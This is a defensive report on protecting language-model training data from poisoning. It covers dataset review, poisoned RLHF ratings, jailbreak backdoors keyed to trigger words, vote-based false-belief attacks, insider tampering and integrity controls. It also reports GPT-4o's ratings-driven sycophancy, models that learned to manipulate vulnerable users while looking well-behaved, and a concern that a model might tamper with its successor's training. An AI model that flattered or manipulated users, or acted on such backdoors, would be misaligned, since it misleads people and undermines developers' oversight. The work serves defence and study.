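Reading 10,000 documents from a pretraining set at one a minute would take about a month of full-time work. If the reader found nothing wrong, the developer could be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of the dataset was bad. In a dataset of 260 million documents, 0.03% is 78,000, more than 300 times the 250 that were planted.

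Spot checks are much more useful for a fine-tuning set. A reviewer would probably find a bad example within two hours if the set contained 250 of them, and within two or three days if it contained 30. If the dataset records who wrote each item, the developer could then read everything else by the same contributor. OpenAssistant kept such records, so its moderators could delete all of a user's messages.

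The formula gives the chance that a reader will come across a bad example, but the reader must also recognise it. A reader who recognises 80% of bad examples would need to read about 150 examples instead of 120. If the planted examples look exactly like good ones, the reader won't recognise them, however many examples they read.

### Holding Wikipedia edits until someone approves them

Most editions of Wikipedia show edits immediately and leave volunteers to undo bad ones, often within minutes. Some use software called FlaggedRevs, which keeps showing readers the last approved version until a trusted editor has checked the new one. People without accounts always have to wait for this check, and new members have to wait until they have made enough edits to earn the community's trust. German Wikipedia automatically gives editors trusted status after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment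 explaining the change.

In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 Wikipedia language editions in the year before and the year after each introduced prepublication moderation. They counted edits that were visible to readers and later reversed. To compare large and small editions, they measured changes in standard deviations, which show how much an edition's monthly count usually varies. The number of these edits fell by 1.3 standard deviations overall, and by nearly 1.8 for edits made by people without accounts.

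This drop is large but partly automatic, because edits that reviewers reject before publication never become visible. The measure also misses harmful edits that a reviewer approved and nobody reversed, which matter most for deliberate poisoning.

The quality of submitted edits did not clearly change. Tran and colleagues had expected people to take more care when they knew someone would check their work, but other editors still reversed about the same share of edits. The system therefore hid bad edits but did not reduce the work of finding them.

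The change had little effect on whether newcomers came back. Beforehand, 67% of registered newcomers whose first edit was never published edited again within about two months. The rate fell by about 2% afterwards. There was some evidence that people without accounts edited less. The study could have missed effects of up to about 0.4 standard deviations, so moderate harm in other areas remains possible.

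The delay depends on how many reviewers an edition has. In 2022, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people who could approve edits, and the median wait for someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422, and the median wait was more than 13 days. Twenty-four language editions adopted the system before the Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting more in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time needed to set it up and maintain it. English Wikipedia uses a similar system on a much smaller scale.

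A 13-day delay is frustrating for an editor but hardly matters to a developer who will use the data for a year. Tran and colleagues worked from public files that record which versions had passed review, so a developer could use the same kind of files to select the latest approved version of each article. This would protect better against unnoticed edits than a fixed holding period like the one Carlini and colleagues proposed, because an unchecked edit would stay out until someone reviewed it instead of going in when the period ended.

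An attacker could still earn trusted status by making several hundred good edits. After that, the software would publish the attacker's edits without review. The 300-edit requirement makes each trusted account more work to obtain, but it doesn't limit what or how much the account can then add.

### What reviewers fail to notice

The calculations above assume that a bad item looks bad to most people, but attackers can choose examples that don't. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "clean label" for planted examples that carry the same label a person would give them. A reviewer who checks these labels will find them correct. The harmful pattern appears only across many examples, as it does when one model passes hidden preferences to another through ordinary-looking text.

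The review also describes an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to bias a model, including on subjects that the answers didn't mention. OpenAssistant's reviewers might have accepted many such answers. Under their guidelines, they were not to mark down an opinion just because they disagreed with it, as long as the user had asked for one and the answer broke no other rule. That rule is sensible for a single answer, but a moderator would have to look at all of one person's answers together to see a slant.

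Few experiments have tested whether people can find planted training examples, and the recent ones are small or use images. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), six doctoral students in machine learning each searched a set of 100 short film reviews that contained one planted review. They had read the paper on the method and had unlimited time, but didn't know how many reviews were planted, if any. Two of the six found it. The researchers rightly draw no conclusion from such a small test, since two in six is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

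If each reviewer actually caught one in three planted texts, a majority vote would make detection worse. At least two of three independent reviewers would flag a planted text only 26% of the time, compared with 33% for one reviewer alone. A majority vote improves recall only if each reviewer catches more than half of the bad items. For harder cases, letting any one reviewer send an item to a moderator works better, and would catch 70% with the same three reviewers.

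*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a larger test with images. Researchers told 20 people what planted images typically look like, then asked them to pick the planted image from groups of five. The participants did no better than chance, and no voting rule can help when every reviewer is guessing.

These tests were easier than real reviewing in one important way, because planted items were much more common. They made up one in 100 texts in the student test and one in five images in the picture test. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), half the text items on each page shown to crowd workers were planted. A person checking a real dataset might read thousands of good examples without meeting a planted one, and would have little reason to stay suspicious. However, researchers had designed the planted items to be hard to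 spot, and real attackers may be less skilled. None of the tests used the long questions and answers that make up most modern fine-tuning data.

Even experts overlook ordinary mistakes. The three annotators who judged errors for Weber-Genzel and colleagues sometimes missed crucial details and revised their judgements when they discussed the examples. The team chose discussion over a majority vote because it found the task difficult. Discussion probably gave better answers, but the team couldn't measure how often the annotators would have agreed on their own. It also removes the independence that the voting calculation depends on, since one confident person can persuade the others. A project can keep some of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgement by having people record their own judgements before they talk. People also disagree when there is no clear error to find, as OpenAI's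 InstructGPT contractors often did when they ranked answers.

Tiredness probably makes reviewers miss more, but the projects described here didn't measure by how much. In the OpenAssistant survey, 41% of contributors found the tasks repetitive. A project could measure the effect with little extra work by spreading items with known answers through each session and comparing early results with late ones. Time limits could also make reviewers miss more. A reviewer who follows OpenAssistant's instruction to research the facts may need ten minutes for one answer, and someone who earns points or money for each completed task has a reason to skip the research.

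Some projects now use AI to reduce this work. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* found that careful review took a lot of time and sustained attention, so the project built two AI agents to help. One assesses each new task alone. The other compares it with existing tasks, which suits software because a person can't keep hundreds of tasks in mind. The project periodically uses the human reviewers' comments to improve the agents' instructions, and the paper reports that this shortens reviews.

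Reviewers may start to trust the agent and stop checking the data themselves. If three people read the same AI assessment before they vote, their votes are no longer independent, and they may all miss whatever it missed. That could matter a great deal for planted examples, because even a fully briefed model missed nearly all the poisoned answers in Draganov and colleagues' data. Reviewers can keep most of their independence if they see the agent's assessment only after submitting their own.

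## Ratings and feedback from users

Some chatbot developers also train on ratings from users. These are hard to review because a thumbs-down contains no text, so a reviewer can't tell from the rating whether the user was disappointed or trying to corrupt the model. Developers also can't choose these contributors in advance, and new ratings arrive all day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

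*Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback buttons, found that users couldn't change a rating after submitting it. The users it surveyed mostly gave feedback on how well the model performed, and less often on harmful, biased or misleading answers. Even honest ratings may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model causes harm.

### From a rating to a change in behaviour

People can't rate every answer that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They train it on preference data, typically people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores gives the predicted chance that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

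P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

The chatbot then answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point. Developers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No person rates the answers in this last stage, so any mistake the reward model learned from human ratings can affect the chatbot's answers to everyone.

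Some methods train the chatbot directly, without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can use single answers rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Product users usually rate one answer at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used such ratings from the Meta AI chatbot. Users could add a heart to an answer, which they did for about one message in 1,000. The team assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart. They used this model alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety, that were trained on expert annotations.

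Because hearts are so rare, someone who gives them freely can have far more influence than a typical user. A person who gives 20 hearts supplies as many as Meta would normally get from 20,000 messages.

### Dishonest annotators

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested what dishonest annotators could do to this process. They used about 42,500 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic, in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In some of these comparisons, Rando and Tramèr added a trigger word to the prompt and marked the harmful answer as the better one, to create a backdoor that would make the chatbot comply with harmful requests.

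The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Comparisons poisoned | Normal prompts | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to make the reward model score the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the trigger appeared. Accuracy on normal prompts did not fall, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem.

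The chatbot itself was harder to corrupt. An attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, whether the chatbot had 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 3% was enough if they all concerned a single harmful topic, but the backdoor then had little effect on other topics. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF can tolerate some poison because it already has to tolerate honest annotators who disagree. They think poisoning 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

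The experiment assumed that nobody checked for dishonest labels and that the developer used the same prompts to train both the reward model and the chatbot. In Anthropic's dataset, the person who wrote each prompt also judged the answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these jobs to different people, but didn't test this. If dishonest annotators did 5% of the writing and 5% of the judging, and software assigned the work at random, only 0.25% of comparisons would have both a dishonest prompt and a dishonest judgement. For that share to reach 5%, dishonest annotators would need to make up about 22% of the workforce. Chat products lack this protection, because the person who asks a question is normally the one who rates the answer.

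### Votes that change the model for everyone

People have tried to corrupt chatbots through ordinary use since at least 2016, when Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of launch because Twitter users got it to post racist messages. Ratings seem safer because users can't write the answers they rate, and each person supplies only a tiny share of the data. Many researchers also believed that training on preferences changes a model's tone but not its knowledge.

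Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one user could change a model with only prompts and votes. Their simulated attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes gave a false answer, then upvoted that answer. The team trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a mix of these votes and ordinary feedback. In most tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

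The team then asked the retrained model to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

The attack was less reliable when the model had to write its own answer. The model wrote an insecure piece of code in 60% of programming answers, but usually ignored the invented facts. Even when half of 10,000 examples came from the attacker, it repeated a falsehood in only 16% of its answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can bring out behaviour a model has already learned more easily than they can replace its existing knowledge.

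Adding ordinary votes to dilute the malicious ones gave little protection in the multiple-choice tests. With 100 malicious votes and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share, as it did for planted documents. But the team didn't test the much larger volume of ratings that a popular chatbot might collect. The results above are for training with KTO. With DPO, the team reports an effect of only 11% on the multiple-choice questions.

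A vote contains no text, but the attacker's prompts in these experiments contained the false claims. A developer who checked the prompts as well as the votes might have caught many of these claims, but the experiments didn't include such a check.

### When honest ratings make a model worse

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

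People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so honest ratings could have made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much of the change came from ratings. It said newer data and changes to the model's memory might also have contributed.

The results of OpenAI's standard pre-release tests looked good, but none of the required tests specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The trial used measures such as thumbs ratings, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that ratings had helped to cause. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response.

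The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It started adding sycophancy tests to its release process, committed to blocking releases over problems with behaviour even when the metrics are good, and planned a testing phase that users could join. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. Limits on who could rate answers would have done little to prevent the problem, because it didn't depend on anyone abusing the rating buttons.

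Meta had found a milder problem in a live test of three versions of its chatbot, each with at least a million prompts. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on users' heart reactions.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
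| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye when the conversation wasn't over.

Training on ratings can also make a model treat some users worse than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of them were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

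### Limits per user and checks for unusual raters

A developer can limit how many ratings it uses from each account. An attacker then needs more accounts, as with limits on paid contributors, but free chatbot accounts are usually much easier to get than verified workers' accounts. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) propose controls on feedback for a tool that checks computer code: per-user limits, filters for unusual feedback and expert review of samples. They haven't yet run the system, so they have no results for these controls.

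Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes produce a public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking if the site had no protection. It recommends logins, limits on each account and checks for unusual voting patterns. It didn't look at the use of these votes in training.

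In simulations, the pattern check could identify attackers who voted for one model whenever it appeared and at random otherwise. Attackers could avoid detection by following the public ranking in their other votes. Publishing a slightly altered ranking made these attackers detectable too, but it also made the ranking less useful to everyone else. A chatbot developer has an advantage because outsiders can't normally see other people's ratings and copy them.

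The study's threshold was set so that about 1% of honest voters would fail the check. Among a million honest raters, that would be about 10,000 people. Ignoring their ratings might do little harm if their views were typical, but banning their accounts would be much harder to justify.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much screening raters can improve the trained model. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users, half of whom were trolls. To find the trolls, they trained the classifier on part of the data and had it predict the labels in the rest. They then removed examples where the user's label differed from the prediction, users whose labels differed too often, or both.

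The table shows the classifier's error rate. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The other trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and always labelled them safe.

| Screening | Honest users only | Half ordinary trolls | Half trolls who labelled unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
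| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll examples | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Removing both suspicious users and suspicious examples worked well against ordinary trolls and did little harm when everyone was honest. But all three filters made the classifier worse when trolls labelled only unsafe messages and called them safe. The experiments were small, with about 20 users and ten messages each, and trolls are unlikely to make up half of a real product's raters.

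Screening raters can also change what a model learns about disputed questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many recorded answers aren't real preferences, so some of these reversals may be improvements. But screening users can also exclude a sincere minority, just as screening paid annotators can.

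Outsiders often can't carry out these checks. The preference datasets available for study typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Applying a per-user filter also requires knowing which ratings came from the same person.

### Delay before use

Collecting ratings for a while before training gives the developer time to notice a burst of votes or a group of accounts acting together. Meta did this with an earlier public chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a plan to train on user interactions in successive large batches instead of updating the model live. This delay plausibly helps keep out bad ratings, but the effect has not been measured.

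A delay probably helps less with ratings than with Wikipedia edits. Volunteers correct many bad edits during the delay, but no one outside the company can see and correct a dishonest thumbs-down, so the company has to use the time to investigate.

### Trusted raters and expert review

A developer can limit the effect of user ratings by also using judgements from people it trusts. Meta did this with its helpfulness and safety reward models. Reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss in helpfulness from 16% to 4%, but also removed about two thirds of the gain in hearts. Lowering the weight reduces the influence of honest and dishonest users equally, so it works even if the developer can't tell them apart. Han and colleagues suggest training for hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score, but they haven't tested this.

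Comparing individual users with trusted raters is harder than comparing paid annotators with them. Paid annotators can all rate the same answers, but chatbot users have different conversations and rarely rate the same thing, so the developer would need experts to rate some of those answers again. Most users give so few ratings that one or two disagreements with the experts would not show that a user is unreliable. A user who had given hundreds of ratings would be easier to assess.

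Experts could also review a random sample of all ratings. If 1% were malicious, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one malicious rating. But that rating might just be a thumbs-down on a good answer, which an honest user could also have given. Reviewing a sample is therefore better for estimating how often experts and users disagree than for identifying attackers. For user ratings, this kind of review is still only a proposal, and its effect has not been measured.

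### Keeping ratings out of training

The surest control is not to train on user ratings, but this discards useful information. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta trained BlenderBot 3x on conversations and feedback from the public, and *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that human evaluators rated it above BlenderBot 3, although problems remained. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ratings and how much from the conversations.

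Developers can also reserve ratings for testing finished models. Across ten versions of its chatbot that Meta hadn't directly trained to earn hearts, the average scores from its reward model for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore use the scores to block a version that users were likely to enjoy less. Dishonest ratings could still influence which version it released, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that honest ones can mislead a developer at this stage too.

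Another option is to restrict what ratings can affect. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's tool, fixed programs decide which security flaws to report, and the language model only explains them. Bad feedback could make an explanation worse but couldn't stop the tool from reporting a flaw. Developers can't separate a general chatbot's functions so neatly, but they could leave user ratings out of training on medical or security questions.

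### What developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have said they use feedback from users in training. OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o episode explain how it tests models before release, but don't mention any screening of the people who rate answers.

Han and colleagues at Meta reported that users seldom gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. They tried filtering out the examples that caused this, but the filter helped only slightly. They decided against major filtering, kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward model. These experiments date from 2025, and Meta's current products may use different methods.

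Developers have a reason to keep exact limits secret, as they do with filters, but they could still say whether they limit ratings per account and what share of ratings they reject.

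## Control over who can open and change the stored dataset

Training data from every source ends up as files on the developer's computers, and the people who manage those files can change them after filtering and review are finished. Developers control access with two kinds of permission. Write permission lets someone add, change or delete records, and read permission lets someone open and copy them. Many people and programs need only one. For example, the program that trains the model needs to read the dataset but not change it, while an annotator needs to add new answers but may not need to see anyone else's.

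Banerjee and Aarne think insiders are a particular risk for fine-tuning data. Most of it comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs access inside the company to poison it. An insider can also study the filters before writing something to get past them. They think developers probably check this data less strictly than web pages, because they expect attacks from the public and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. They rate an insider attack as moderately likely, based on judgement rather than a count of incidents.

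### Safeguards on changes

Each person should have a separate account with only the access their work requires. If ten people share a login, the company can't tell which of them made a change. When someone moves to another team, the company also has to remove the permissions they no longer need, which is easy to forget. AI agents that write code or prepare data need their own restricted accounts as well. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a future model with goals of its own might tamper with the training of its successor.

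Version history keeps the earlier text of every record, along with who changed it and when, so the company can undo a bad change. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommends storing each lasting change as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The NSA wrote the guidance with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK.

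A signed list of hashes shows whether anything has changed since approval. The company computes a cryptographic hash of every record and digitally signs the list. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the signature, someone who changed a record could also replace its hash in the list. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so a list for the 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents behind Olmo 3 would need about 310 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer hashes only whole files, as in the sealed release described in *Think Twice*, a mismatch shows which file changed but not which record in it.

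A company can also require a second person to approve each change before it takes effect. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to alter the data. The rule also has to cover system administrators and executives. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need.

Logs record who opened or changed what, but someone who can edit the log can hide a change. One defence is to include the hash of the previous entry in each new one:

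hash of entry n = H(text of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the stored one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so another team should keep a copy of the latest hash. Alternatively, the company can store the log on a device that allows each entry to be written only once.

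Finally, the company needs to be able to find and remove everything that one person contributed, as OpenAssistant's moderators could. This becomes harder when software merges records or a model paraphrases them, since each new version must stay linked to its source. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend logging every filter and transformation. Permanent records can also conflict with a duty to delete data. According to the NSA guidance, a developer may need to delete old material even from a database designed only for additions. The log can still record the deletion without keeping the deleted text.

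### An employee changes 250 records after approval

Suppose a company approves a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples on Monday, signs the list of their hashes, and starts training on Friday. On Tuesday, an employee whose job includes correcting typos changes 250 of the examples to plant a backdoor.

| Safeguard | What happens | When the company finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Named account with limited access | The system accepts the changes, because this employee may edit the records | It doesn't, unless it withdrew write permission on Monday and sees the failed attempt |
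| Version history | The system keeps the old text and the employee's name | When somebody looks |
| Signed list of hashes | 250 records no longer match | At the next check, or on Friday if the training program checks |
| Second person's approval | The changes wait for a colleague | On Tuesday or Wednesday, before they take effect |
| Log that nobody can rewrite | The system records the changes permanently | On Tuesday if a rule raises an alarm, otherwise during an investigation |
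| Tracing by contributor | Staff can find the employee's other work | Only after something else has raised suspicion |

The hash check can catch poisoned text that a filter or reviewer would miss, because any change to the text changes the hash, even if the new text looks harmless. But if the employee had planted the 250 examples before Monday, the company would have approved them, and every later check would have passed.

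If the company checks the hashes on Thursday night but the training program doesn't read the files until Friday, someone can change the files in between. The NSA guidance recommends checking the database's certificate when a training run accesses it. If the check fails, the developer should abort the training and audit the whole database. The employee also mustn't hold the signing key, or they could sign a new list of hashes that matches the altered records.

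The colleague who approves changes might not read all 250. If they read ten and have a 5% chance of recognising each as harmful, they have a 40% chance of stopping the attack:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

They would do better to ask why anyone needs to change 250 approved examples. The employee could avoid raising that question by making a few changes a day among hundreds of real corrections, though this would take longer than the four days in the example.

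If the company discovers the changes after training, it can use version history to restore the dataset within minutes. But the model has already learned from the altered examples, and 250 could be more than enough to create a backdoor with a dataset this size. The safest remedy is to discard the fine-tuned model and repeat the fine-tuning with the last clean copy of the dataset.

These safeguards slow down honest work. If staff make 200 corrections a week and a colleague spends two minutes approving each, the approvals take almost seven hours. Recomputing hashes for an 89-terabyte dataset would also take about 25 hours on a machine that reads one gigabyte a second. Banerjee and Aarne say the extra work discourages companies from adopting many of these measures, and they call for research into versions that are easier to use.

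### Documents that anyone could open

Scale AI failed at the most basic of these controls in 2025. Business Insider found that it had managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. TechRepublic reports that the journalists reviewed 85 documents containing thousands of pages, including instructions for contractors and some training data. At least seven were confidential Google manuals, and one xAI project included 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation.

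Most of this was a failure to control who could read the files, but the editable files also created a risk of poisoning. Changing the instructions could affect every answer that contractors write afterwards, whereas changing an existing answer affects only that example. Google Docs keeps a version history, but it doesn't show the name of someone who edits through an open link without signing in.

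Other files contained contractors' personal email addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Someone who could edit those lists might have been able to get an honest contractor removed or protect a dishonest one. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. TechRepublic's account doesn't mention anyone changing a file to influence a model, and open links would have made such a change hard to trace.

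### Insiders who damaged training

The best-documented insider case ended in a criminal conviction in Beijing. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report based on information from Chinese prosecutors, a technology company told an engineer named Wang and his colleagues in the summer of 2024 to move their files to a new group of servers. The company said their department would then lose access to the old servers.

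Wang's old login still worked in September. He used it to look for his own department's files and found none. He then tried to list the files of the department that developed AI games. When the system was slow to respond, he ordered it to delete everything in that department's directory and went home. Maintenance staff stopped the command 17 hours later, after it had removed 89 terabytes, including training material and models the company had built itself.

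Wang said he thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computers to run models, and concluded that he was making room for those models. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026) reports that a higher court rejected his appeal on 26 June 2026.

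The company could have prevented this by closing the old accounts when it said it would, or by stopping one department from deleting another's files. An alarm for mass deletion would have limited the damage. The command deleted about five terabytes an hour on average, so stopping it after one hour would have saved more than 90% of the lost files. Version history stored on the same servers might not have helped, because Wang had the highest level of access and could have deleted it too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping further copies in separate locations.

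ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sued a former intern in 2024. According to TechNode (2024), the company claims he tampered with the code of a model-training project in June and July of that year because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance is seeking 8 million yuan, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that unverified social media posts had alleged damage of up to $10 million and said that he attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance says the interference didn't affect its official projects.

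Neither case involved secretly changing training examples to alter what a model learns. People were bound to notice Wang's deletion once they tried to use the files. ByteDance's claim concerns code, so checking hashes of the training data would not have revealed the alleged interference. A successful secret change might never become public, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that attempts are rare.

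### Protecting the filters as well as the data

An insider can also let in bad data by changing the filtering software. Banerjee and Aarne describe one attack that replaces a filter with a less accurate one, and another that corrupts the filter during development, for example by poisoning the examples it learns from. A single changed setting could let through far more than 250 documents without altering any stored record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting filter code in the same ways as data, including approval by several people and permanent logs.

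They also suggest regularly adding known bad examples that the filter should catch. If the filter suddenly misses them, someone may have tampered with it. The developer has to remove these examples before training. The examples can't reveal a change that affects only other kinds of poison, and someone who knew which ones the developer used could make sure the tampered filter still caught them.

Companies can give different teams different parts of the filtering process, so that an insider can't easily learn how to get past all of it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that this division makes people less productive, could lead to worse filters, and concentrates power in the few who know the whole system. An honest engineer who can't see the other stages may also fail to notice a gap between them.

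### Who may read a dataset

The owner of a gated dataset describes it publicly but gives the files only to people who request them. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing datasets, the owner can review each request or have the site automatically approve everyone who accepts the terms. Automatic approval mostly gives the owner a list of the people who requested access. For more sensitive data, an owner might also ask for proof of employment, a research plan and a signed agreement.

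Gating can protect private information, such as medical records or chatbot conversations, and restrict dangerous material, such as requests for weapons instructions used to teach a model to refuse. It also keeps attackers from learning which planted items reached the dataset, knowledge they could use to improve their next attempt.

Once the owner has shared a file, they can do little to stop the recipient from passing it on. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but everyone with permission to read the data can also decrypt it. The NSA guidance recommends replacing sensitive details with realistic invented ones where possible, so that a leaked copy does less harm. The finished model can also leak some information to someone who has never opened the dataset, as happened in Furukawa and Oprea's experiment.

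Restricting access also makes it harder for outsiders to find contamination. Thiel found the abuse images in LAION-5B because anyone could download the list of addresses. Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments pass Olmo 3's filters because the Allen Institute publishes its data and methods. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors of a finished model also usually benefit from seeing its training data.

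An owner can give auditors partial access to the data, such as a computer on which they can search it but not copy it. This protects most of the data and lets auditors look for known problems. It works less well for unexpected problems, which people often find by browsing or by running their own software. The owner also chooses who gets access, and may be tempted to refuse a critic.

### Tests that developers shouldn't train on

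Test developers restrict who can read their questions for a different reason, to keep them out of training data. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real faults in open-source software. OpenAI audited the test in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training. It concluded that the test was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

The people who run a private test keep its questions out of training data by publishing only the scores. But if the model runs on its developer's servers, the questions have to pass through them, and the testers depend on the developer's promise not to store the questions or train on them. The questions must also be new. SWE-bench Verified took its problems from public software projects, so even if the test were made private, a model could already have learned a repair from the original project.

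Private benchmarks are harder for outsiders to check, so serious errors can stay hidden. OpenAI also examined 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which is a separate problem from leakage. Outsiders could investigate such faults because the problems were public. With a private benchmark, they would have to rely on the owner to find and report them.

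### What official guidance and laws require

The NSA guidance covers most of the safeguards on changes, including access controls, hashes and signatures from the people who revise the data. It also suggests that dataset buyers require formal certification that the data contain no known compromised material. But the guidance is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it. The guidance is intended mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, such as government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

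Parts of the guidance fit poorly with later research. It says that adding good data makes training more robust against a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that this hardly changes the number needed for a simple backdoor. The guidance also says that sudden changes in a system's performance are more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones, but Hu and colleagues' benchmark results showed that a backdoor may cause no visible change until someone uses the trigger. Hashes and access controls don't depend on either assumption.

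The US standards agency NIST provides more detailed advice. Its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes limited access and approval by two people. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their systems, but it is usually voluntary for private companies. In SP 800-218A, a voluntary supplement for developers of generative AI published in 2024, NIST recommends protecting training data from unauthorised changes and confirming its integrity before use. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write further voluntary frameworks with concrete instructions for protecting AI systems throughout development.

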